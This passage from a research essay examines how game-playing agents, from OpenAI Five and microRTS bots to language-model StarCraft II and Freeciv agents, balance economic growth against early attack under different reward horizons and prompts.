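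A higher win rate doesn't show how an agent won. The agents with longer horizons may have farmed more, chosen better moments to attack towers, or saved their strongest abilities for important fights. Berner and colleagues did not publish gold totals, the time of the first group attack, or game lengths for any of the five horizons, though they could have taken all three from the games they had already played.

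### Why a longer horizon can mean less farming

OpenAI's researchers expected a longer horizon to shift their Dota 2 agent away from farming, though the obvious guess is that a more patient agent invests more. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski) says that the high discount factor led the agent to prioritize destroying towers and winning over "short-term gains (farming, kills)". On this view, farming is the impatient choice because killing a creep yields gold within seconds.

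OpenAI raised the June 2018 agent's discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened its horizon from about one minute to more than seven. The agent still took towers early and farmed poorly. A seven-minute horizon was evidently not enough to make it farm patiently, although it had much less training than the 2019 agent.

Some observers blamed the early aggression on poor planning. In a Reddit thread about the August 2018 match, the writer Gwern argued that OpenAI's training method should make very long-range plans hard to learn, so people might win by surviving the initial rush and gaining an advantage later. Another user asked whether attacking early might be the best way to play, and Gwern accepted that it might. OpenAI Five's defeats in long games that month support Gwern's suspicion, but they could have resulted from either a short horizon or too little practice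 in long games.

A longer horizon can even change an agent's choice and then change it back. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths. The left path pays 10 immediately. The right path pays nothing at first, then 50, then takes 50 away. The right path is therefore worth

50γ − 50γ²

This is more than 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left and takes the 10. A moderately patient agent goes right, because the 50 keeps much of its value and the later loss is discounted more. A very patient agent goes left again, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel out.

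An early Nexus that the opponent destroys works the same way. A moderately patient agent would build it for the income, but a more patient one would give full weight to the attack that follows and might build soldiers instead. If the opponent never attacks, the Nexus is more like Samiei and colleagues' other example, in which the right path leads to a single prize of 200 and every agent with γ above roughly 0.5 takes it. So the effect of a longer horizon on expansion depends on whether the opponent punishes it.

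Samiei and colleagues also trained simple agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best, although the agents had up to 5,000 steps to finish. The researchers also tried horizons of up to 512 steps and no discount at all. Longer horizons did better when the items were fewer or more spread out. So the most far-sighted agent doesn't necessarily gather the most, even when gathering is the whole goal. But this was a tiny problem with no opponent, and the agents used a table of values instead of a neural network.

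Risk is another reason to expect a longer horizon to change the balance. *Cheese* openings are gambles. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that agents which must survive on a limited budget tend to gamble when few rounds remain and play safe when many do. In one of its examples, the agent stops choosing the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds. This could apply to OpenAI Five, which collected rewards throughout a game and so lost future rewards by falling behind. It applies less well to an agent rewarded only for the result, which should take whichever option wins more often, however risky, if delay carries no penalty.

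### What happened when only the result counted

For the win-only run, Berner and colleagues removed the rewards for gold, experience, towers and everything else except the outcome, and set the horizon to one hour. With that horizon, a result 45 minutes away keeps about 47% of its value, compared with less than a millionth with a three-minute horizon.

A one-hour discount horizon still slightly favors faster wins. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, a plan that wins 60% of games after 20 minutes is worth about as much as one that wins 65% after 45 minutes. The slower plan is therefore better only if it wins more than about five percentage points more often. AlphaStar's reward was undiscounted, so any higher win rate would justify the slower plan.

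Berner and colleagues were surprised that the agent learned to play reasonably well. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, about 100 points below the version that beat OG. It consistently beat OpenAI's hand-written bot, which is rated a little over 100 and can beat beginners but not amateurs. The agent also needed far more practice than the comparison agent, which had the usual shaped reward and a three-minute horizon.

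Berner and colleagues watched some games played by the agent rewarded only for winning. They thought it played less effectively than the comparison agent early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. Neither agent trained on human games, so this run is the closest thing in Dota 2 to a test of what an agent learns from winning alone.

The weak opening probably reflects how the training method assigns credit to earlier actions. OpenAI's method evaluated an action mostly by what happened in the next few seconds, plus any change in the network's own prediction of later rewards. A hero who farmed well at five minutes therefore got credit only if the network had already learned that richer teams tend to win. The network can learn this most easily just before an Ancient falls, when the result is nearly settled, and must then extend it to earlier and earlier positions. Partway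 through this process, an agent would play the end of a game better than the opening. Berner and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their description.

If it is right, the run shows little about the strong prediction that an agent trained to win will put growth before attack in most games. The agent may have played poorly at the start because it farmed badly, fought too early or stood in the wrong places. It may have been strong in late fights because it preferred fighting or because it had learned that part of the game first. Berner and colleagues again give no figures for gold, first attacks or game length. They also changed the reward and the horizon together, so even a clear difference in style would have had two possible causes.

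An earlier test of OpenAI's one-on-one bot went better. The normal bot got rewards for last hits and kills, but OpenAI trained another version only on winning or losing. Training took about ten times as long and stalled for a while in the middle, but the bot reached the level of semi-professional players. It was rated 70, compared with 90 for the best one-on-one bot. These ratings are evidently on a different scale from the later ones, on which a bot that loses to amateurs scores 105. OpenAI didn't report how many creeps the win-only bot killed, but a player could hardly reach that level while ignoring gold. Since the bot had no reward for gold, the result is decent evidence for the weak prediction that an agent trained to win will invest some resources in growth.

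### A win-only agent that attacked sooner

A small experiment in microRTS shows more directly how the reward can change an agent's behaviour. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) wanted to reward an agent only for the result without leaving it to find a winning plan by chance, so they trained it alongside a helper. The helper earned points for winning, harvesting, making workers, constructing buildings, attacking, making soldiers and approaching the enemy base. The main agent earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else. At first it carried out the helper's choices 95% of the time. That share then fell, reaching zero in two of the three versions they tried.

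The opponent was a bot that acted mostly at random. An agent trained on the shaped reward built workers, barracks and soldiers and attacked enemy units, but in the typical game shown it still hadn't won after 6,000 time steps. The agent trained on the game's result was about to win at step 440.

So removing the rewards for growth made this agent attack much earlier. Exploration can't easily explain this, since the helper had already shown the main agent how to harvest and build. The likely reason is that the opponent couldn't defend itself. A payback calculation would favor attacking such an enemy immediately, and so would any discount on later wins. Against a competent opponent, the win-only agent might well have put more into its economy. The shaped agent is also a small-scale example of gathering more than was needed to win, but it was rewarded for doing so.

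Shaped rewards are still normal in this game. The 2026 project *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* gives 10 points for a win, 0.3 for harvesting or returning resources, 0.6 for an attack, 0.5 for ordering a soldier and nothing for making a worker. It warns that such rewards "need not rank policies identically to win rate". An agent trained this way receives twice as much for an attack as for a harvest, regardless of which does more to win games.

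### Did OpenAI Five plan its investments?

If a long horizon leads an agent to invest, the agent might have something like a plan for investing. Raiman and colleagues looked for plans in the network's memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict from this memory what would happen next, such as which tower a hero would soon help destroy. The decoders did not choose the agent's actions.

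Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings peaked by about version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until version 56,000. With later versions, the decoders could also make correct predictions further in advance, and the researchers report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. By then they were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a base tower when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

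These results are good evidence that the memory held information about future attacks, but weaker evidence that the agent was following a plan. The memory also summarises where everyone is and how healthy they are, and an experienced spectator could often use that information to guess which tower would be attacked next. A stronger test would change the part of the memory that the decoder reads and check whether the heroes then go somewhere else.

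The study also provides little evidence about economic plans. Raiman and colleagues list future gold as one of the decoders' predictions, but they present results only for buildings, kills, deaths, movement and the chance of winning. They also discounted the training signal with a two-minute horizon, so a building that would fall five minutes later counted for about 8% as much as one about to fall. A five-minute investment plan would therefore have been hard to detect even if the agent had one.

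OpenAI Five may not have needed a reward for gathering resources if it had learned that richer positions tend to lead to wins. A long horizon helps an agent learn this, because wins that come much later can raise the value it assigns to being rich now. But the horizon doesn't itself make wealth valuable, and in a game where early attacks win more often, an agent with the same horizon would learn that instead.

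A cleaner experiment would start from one skilled agent, as Berner and colleagues did, and continue training it with each combination of reward (shaped or the result alone) and horizon (three minutes or one hour). This would avoid most of the difficulty of learning the opening from a distant result. The researchers would record each team's gold at ten minutes, the time of its first five-hero attack and the length of its games. They should also test all four versions against the same opponents, including some that avoid fights, since an agent that plays only copies of itself might change its style because its opponent did.

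## How do language-model agents divide effort between economy and attack?

OpenAI Five could learn only from its own games that richer teams tend to win, while the training data of a language model such as GPT-6 already includes strategy guides and forum posts that contain this idea. Since 2023, researchers have connected language models to StarCraft II by converting the game state into text and the model's replies into commands. Most of these projects give the model its goal only in a written prompt, often with advice about when to expand, and don't train it to win.

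A language-model agent's choice to expand before attacking is weak evidence about what agents learn from winning. Its ideas about the economy came from people, as did much of AlphaStar's opening, and its prompt may have included an instruction to expand. The experiments are more informative about execution, because an agent has to save resources for a new base and several of these agents had no way to do so.

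Researchers mostly test language-model agents against Blizzard's built-in opponents, which come in ten levels. Levels 1 to 7 follow the normal rules, and the top three cheat, for example by seeing more of the map. The level names vary between papers (level 7 is "VeryHard" in some and "Elite" in others), so the numbers are more reliable.

### A controller that never saved for a base

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a Protoss player under the 2026 rules, with eight starting workers. The first version used JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that picks one option from a list. Ordinary game code listed the commands that were currently legal and affordable, such as training a Zealot, attacking, retreating or waiting. JEV chose one in about 0.4 seconds while the game kept running.

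JEV alone played one full game, against a weak level 2 opponent, and reached the 20-minute limit without winning. It made 68 workers but never built a second base. The option to build a Nexus appeared only when JEV had 400 minerals. JEV kept buying cheaper things, so its balance never rose above 335 over 1,024 requests and the option never appeared.

JEV chose to wait in 800 of its 1,020 recorded decisions, but it never went long enough without spending to save up for the Nexus. By the payback model's figures, a full base earns roughly 1,200 minerals a minute, so JEV would have saved enough in about 20 seconds.

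Worker count can be a misleading measure of investment, as this agent's 68 workers show. One base can employ at most about 30 workers. The other 38 cost 1,900 minerals, more than the price of four Nexuses, and brought in almost nothing. By worker count alone, this agent would look extremely greedy, although its income stopped growing early in the game.

JEV's aggression was just as short-lived. It ordered six attacks and seven retreats, and reversed five of the attacks within two seconds. It also built a Stargate and completed two upgrades for flying units, but never ordered a flying unit that could fight. An agent that picks the best-looking option each second can neglect both economy and attack, because both require sticking with a decision.

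### Adding a planner

In the second version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a plan about once a minute. Each plan set targets for workers and bases, spending priorities, and the army's posture. Game code enforced the plan. When the plan included a new base, the code could remove cheaper purchases from JEV's list until there were enough minerals for the base, with exceptions for emergency defence and supply. The code also set different army-size thresholds for starting and ending an attack, and a minimum time before either decision could be reversed.

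In one game at level 7, GPT-6's plan at 1:34 was to reach two bases and 30 workers, and it included the instruction "Start the natural around 19 workers before filling army ceilings." (Players call the nearest expansion site the natural.) At 2:56 the balance reached 400 minerals, and JEV chose the Nexus in 0.39 seconds. The agent had 22 workers by then, so it expanded slightly later than planned.

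| Version | Opponent | Second Nexus ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | Level 2 | Never | Time limit at 20:00 |
| JEV with GPT-6 | Level 5 | 2:42 | Won at 13:28 |
| JEV with GPT-6 | Level 6 | 2:39 | Won at 10:49 |
| JEV with GPT-6 | Level 7 | 2:57 | Won at 12:48 |
| JEV with GPT-6 | Level 7 | 2:46 | Won at 15:55 |
| JEV with GPT-6 | Level 8 | Not given | Lost at 10:14 |

In the four wins, the agent first attacked between 7:22 and 8:11 and held four to six bases at its peak. In the payback model, a Nexus ordered at 2:57 recovers its cost by about 5:47, more than a minute and a half before the earliest attack. All four wins count as growth-first because the second Nexus was ready minutes before the army left.

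The level 8 opponent had a vision advantage but otherwise played normally. At five minutes, the agent's army was worth 900 resources and the opponent's 1,525, and the agent lost without ordering an attack. In the payback model, a player who orders a second Nexus at about 2:50 is still about 600 minerals short at 5:00, close to the actual gap of 625. This agreement is partly luck, because the opponent was presumably investing too, but it suggests that the timing that worked at level 7 left the agent weak when a better-informed opponent could exploit that.

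Ma and colleagues warn that, besides adding the planner, they improved the descriptions of the options and the code that carried them out between the two versions, and that the opponents differed. For example, JEV alone often had the option of training Sentries, a support unit, and trained 17, while the second version never had that option. They recommend repeating the comparison with the same code and the planner switched on or off, then testing the saving rule separately.

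The saving rule might account for much of the improvement. A line of code that reserves 400 minerals once the player has 19 workers would also have produced a second Nexus, without any model fees. Winning games cost an average of $3.71 each, and GPT-6 accounted for 96% of that.

It is also hard to know how much of the early expansion GPT-6 would have chosen without prompting. Ma and colleagues don't print the planner's prompt. The plan format also has a field for the number of bases, so GPT-6 had to address expansion whether or not it would have done so otherwise.

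### TextStarCraft II and the prompt that put bases first

Language-model agents had trouble saving resources well before JEV-Star. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, an environment in which a language model gives broad commands to a Protoss player and scripts move the units. Its prompting method, Chain of Summarization, summarizes recent observations before the model decides. With this method, GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games at level 5. In a separate test of prompts, GPT-3.5 won about 8% of its games at level 6.

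*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* traces some of these losses to routine purchases, which used up the minerals needed for new Nexuses and for Assimilators, the buildings that collect gas. Its prompt therefore split actions into two groups and told GPT-3.5 to check first whether a Nexus or an Assimilator was due. If one was, the only other things the model could order were Probes and Pylons, which raise the supply cap. JEV-Star reserves minerals in the same way, but enforces this in code instead of relying on the model to follow the prompt.

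The prompt had its intended effect on the economy. In one replay the agent started its second Nexus within two minutes. At level 6 it collected 20% more minerals than the TextStarCraft II agent in the first five minutes and 40% more gas in the first eight. It won nine of 12 games at level 6 and three of 12 at level 7. The earlier agent had won none of 12 at level 6.

Both agents used GPT-3.5 in the same environment, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that instructions to invest early help against these opponents. It doesn't isolate the effect of the economy, though, because the new prompt also described two army plans. The agent given that prompt began with Zealots and Stalkers, switched plans at about four minutes and was training Carriers by eight. The prompt also banned early attacks, so the agent didn't choose to grow before attacking.

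### Prompts that favour an early win

The prompt in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* emphasizes attack. It gives the model the aim to "destroy all enemies as soon as possible" and includes a rule to produce as many of the strongest units as it can. The rule lists for Terran and Zerg players also suggest building another base, but the Protoss list does not, so two agents running on the same model could expand differently depending on their race.

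The prompt also makes saving difficult. The model may give only commands the game can carry out immediately, and their total cost can't exceed the minerals in hand. The surrounding code consults the model frequently whenever the agent has more than 170 minerals. An agent that is asked to propose purchases each time it can afford a Zealot will seldom reach 400, although the prompt lists waiting as an acceptable reply. JEV alone stayed on one base under nearly the same conditions.

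In an example printed in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, a Protoss agent had one Nexus, 17 Probes and seven soldiers at 4:18, and five of the soldiers were already attacking the enemy base. The two starting bases were less than half the map's width apart, which favours the attacker. With DeepSeek-V3, the agents' average win took 6:22 at level 6 and 5:45 at level 7. JEV-Star's fastest win took 10:49, but it played on a different map with fewer starting workers. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* gives no base counts for these wins, so the short games are only indirect evidence that its agents invested less in their economies.

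StarEvolve, the agent in the same project, also comes closer than the others to learning from results. Its designers collected 72 winning games, scored the actions in them and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the ones that scored well. An action's score depended on how much the player's units, buildings, workers and army grew over the next 30 seconds:

score = Σ 0.95^k × (growth after k steps), for k = 1 to 20

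Each step lasts about 1.5 seconds. A Nexus takes longer to build than the scoring window, so the score includes none of the income from a new base. It does count a Probe as a new worker and a Zealot as a new soldier. Like a short horizon in reinforcement learning, the score favours purchases that show up in it quickly.

Training on the selected actions raised the model's win rate at level 6 from 55% to 72% and cut its average winning time from 13:32 to 6:50. Some of the speed may come from the scoring rule, but the small model may also have copied the pace of stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3, which already won quickly and evidently supplied some of the training games. The scoring also made the model stronger, since in Terran games at level 7 the full method won 73%, compared with 42% for a version trained on all the winning games without selecting actions.

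The model learned by imitating winners, so it never received a reward for winning. A language model trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own games would be much better evidence, particularly if its prompt contained no strategy advice.

### A checklist or a forecast?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, reused the SC2Arena prompt for a Terran agent and added a revision step to each decision. The language model first proposes actions. Another model, StarWM, predicts what the player would see five seconds later if the agent carried them out, and the language model then revises its proposal.

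The revision prompt is a detailed checklist of economic and aggressive advice written by people. When supply is nearly used up, the agent should build a Supply Depot, Terran's counterpart to the Pylon. When minerals exceed about 400, the agent is told "It's time to expand" and should build another Command Center or more Barracks. Idle soldiers should attack when an enemy is in view.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the checklist from that of the forecast, using the model Qwen3-8B in sets of 20 games at level 7:

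| Version | Collected resources spent | Time blocked by lack of supply | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal only | 33% | 59% | 0 |
| With the checklist | 76% | 9% | 1 |
| With the checklist and an untrained forecaster | 73% | 10% | 2 |
| With the checklist and StarWM | 83% | 6% | 4 |

Nearly all of the improvement in economic management came with the checklist. The forecast seems to have added more to the win rate, though a difference of one or two wins in 20 games could easily be luck. A larger test compared only the first and last versions, which won 5 and 23 of 100 games respectively.

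A five-second forecast can show the model that a purchase is about to leave the player short of minerals, but not that a base will earn back the minerals spent on it, which takes about 35 times as long. In one example, the agent had 18 units of spare supply and proposed another Supply Depot. The forecast showed minerals falling to 50, and the agent trained a worker instead. With the larger Qwen3-32B model, Supply Depots made up 45% of the actions the agent added when revising. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it took the advice to expand.

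### Playing from someone else's memory

A language-model agent can also copy its economic decisions from stored games. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, gave their agent, EpicStar, a memory of five games won by a program that follows hand-written rules. At each moment, EpicStar finds the stored situation most like its own at the same time in the game and takes the action the program took. If that action is to do nothing, EpicStar can instead take an action the language model proposed.

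With GPT-4-Turbo, EpicStar won 75% of its games at level 5, compared with 60% for the TextStarCraft II agent. With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 27 of 40 games at level 5 and 12 of 40 at level 6. When Wu and Hu removed the language model's own proposals, it still won 24 and 7. So most of EpicStar's strength at level 5 came from the stored games, and its balance between economy and attack was largely the same as the rule-following program's.

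The inherited plan coped badly with early pressure. Wu and Hu set the built-in opponent to play in different styles, with eight games against each. At level 6, EpicStar won three games against the style that builds a powerful army, but only one against rushes and one against timed attacks. These samples are tiny, but five stored wins can include only a limited number of responses to a rush.

EpicStar's final positions could also mislead anyone testing the surplus prediction. The agent didn't accept its opponent's surrender, so games continued after it had effectively won, until its population reached the cap. Reaching the cap reflects how the agent interacted with the game and isn't evidence that it favors growth.

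### Programs written by coding agents

With coding agents, researchers can leave strategy out of the prompt. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave commercial coding agents a description of a game, a raw interface and an empty file, with no starter code, strategy or deadline. Each agent wrote a program, tested it in as many games as it liked and decided when to stop. The finished program then played 16 new games without help from a language model.

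The agents knew StarCraft from their training text, so their programs may repeat human openings. But an agent could drop an opening that lost its test games and keep one that won, so test results had more influence on the choice of opening than in any project that relies on a fixed prompt.

| Agent's model | Level 7 | Highest cheating level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% on average | 0% |
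| GPT-6 Astra | 12, 16 and 16 wins of 16 | 16, 5 and 12 wins of 16 |

Huang and Xiao score the programs by wins and not by how they spent their minerals, so the scores alone can't show how the programs divided effort between economy and attack. A program could beat a cheating opponent by attacking before the cheating has much effect, by building a strong economy behind good defences, or by fighting more efficiently. Experience against strong opponents helped. GPT-6 Astra's best program from the highest level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, while the programs it had developed against level 7 won at most one of six against a tougher, cheating opponent.

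In one test game, a StarCraft II program won after 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed, about 35 minutes, and an observer could have concluded that it preferred building to finishing the game. The coding agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army had orders to attack but wandered because it had no record of where any enemy buildings were. After the agent added a systematic search of the map, the program won the same scenario in 67% fewer steps. A long game with a large economy is therefore poor evidence for the surplus prediction until someone has checked that the agent could find its enemy.

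In the same project, agents also played Freeciv, an open-source version of the empire-building strategy game Civilization. Players use a unit called a settler to found a new city, the game's closest equivalent to a new base. In one session, five new settlers disappeared soon after completion. The coding agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which did not help. A line in the game's log then showed that the cities lacked the food to support the settlers. The agent changed its rule to require spare food first, and the next settler survived.

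The final program still won only two of 16 games. Expansion was probably one of several problems, and the agent's careful repair of one didn't fix the others. Results also varied widely on the same task. At an easier Civilization setting, one GPT-5.6 Sol session lasted about 190 hours and produced a program that won no games, while two other sessions produced programs that won 12 and 16 of 16. All three of GPT-6 Astra's programs won every game at the normal setting against one opponent.

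Huang and Xiao released the intermediate versions of these programs, more than 5,000 across all their games. A researcher could replay the StarCraft II versions in order and record when each one ordered its second base and when it first attacked. If early versions rushed and later ones expanded, the agents would have followed the path that DeepMind described for AlphaStar's league without being prompted to.

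Even then, the models' training text would include the strategy guides. A researcher could separate what an agent has read from what it finds out by changing the game's prices, for example by making a Nexus cost 1,200 minerals instead of 400. In the payback model, this raises the total payback time from 2:50 to about 3:41, so a base must start by 1:19 instead of 2:10 to pay for itself before a fight at 5:00. An agent that still expanded on the usual schedule would be following the guides, while one that expanded later or attacked first would be responding to the new price.
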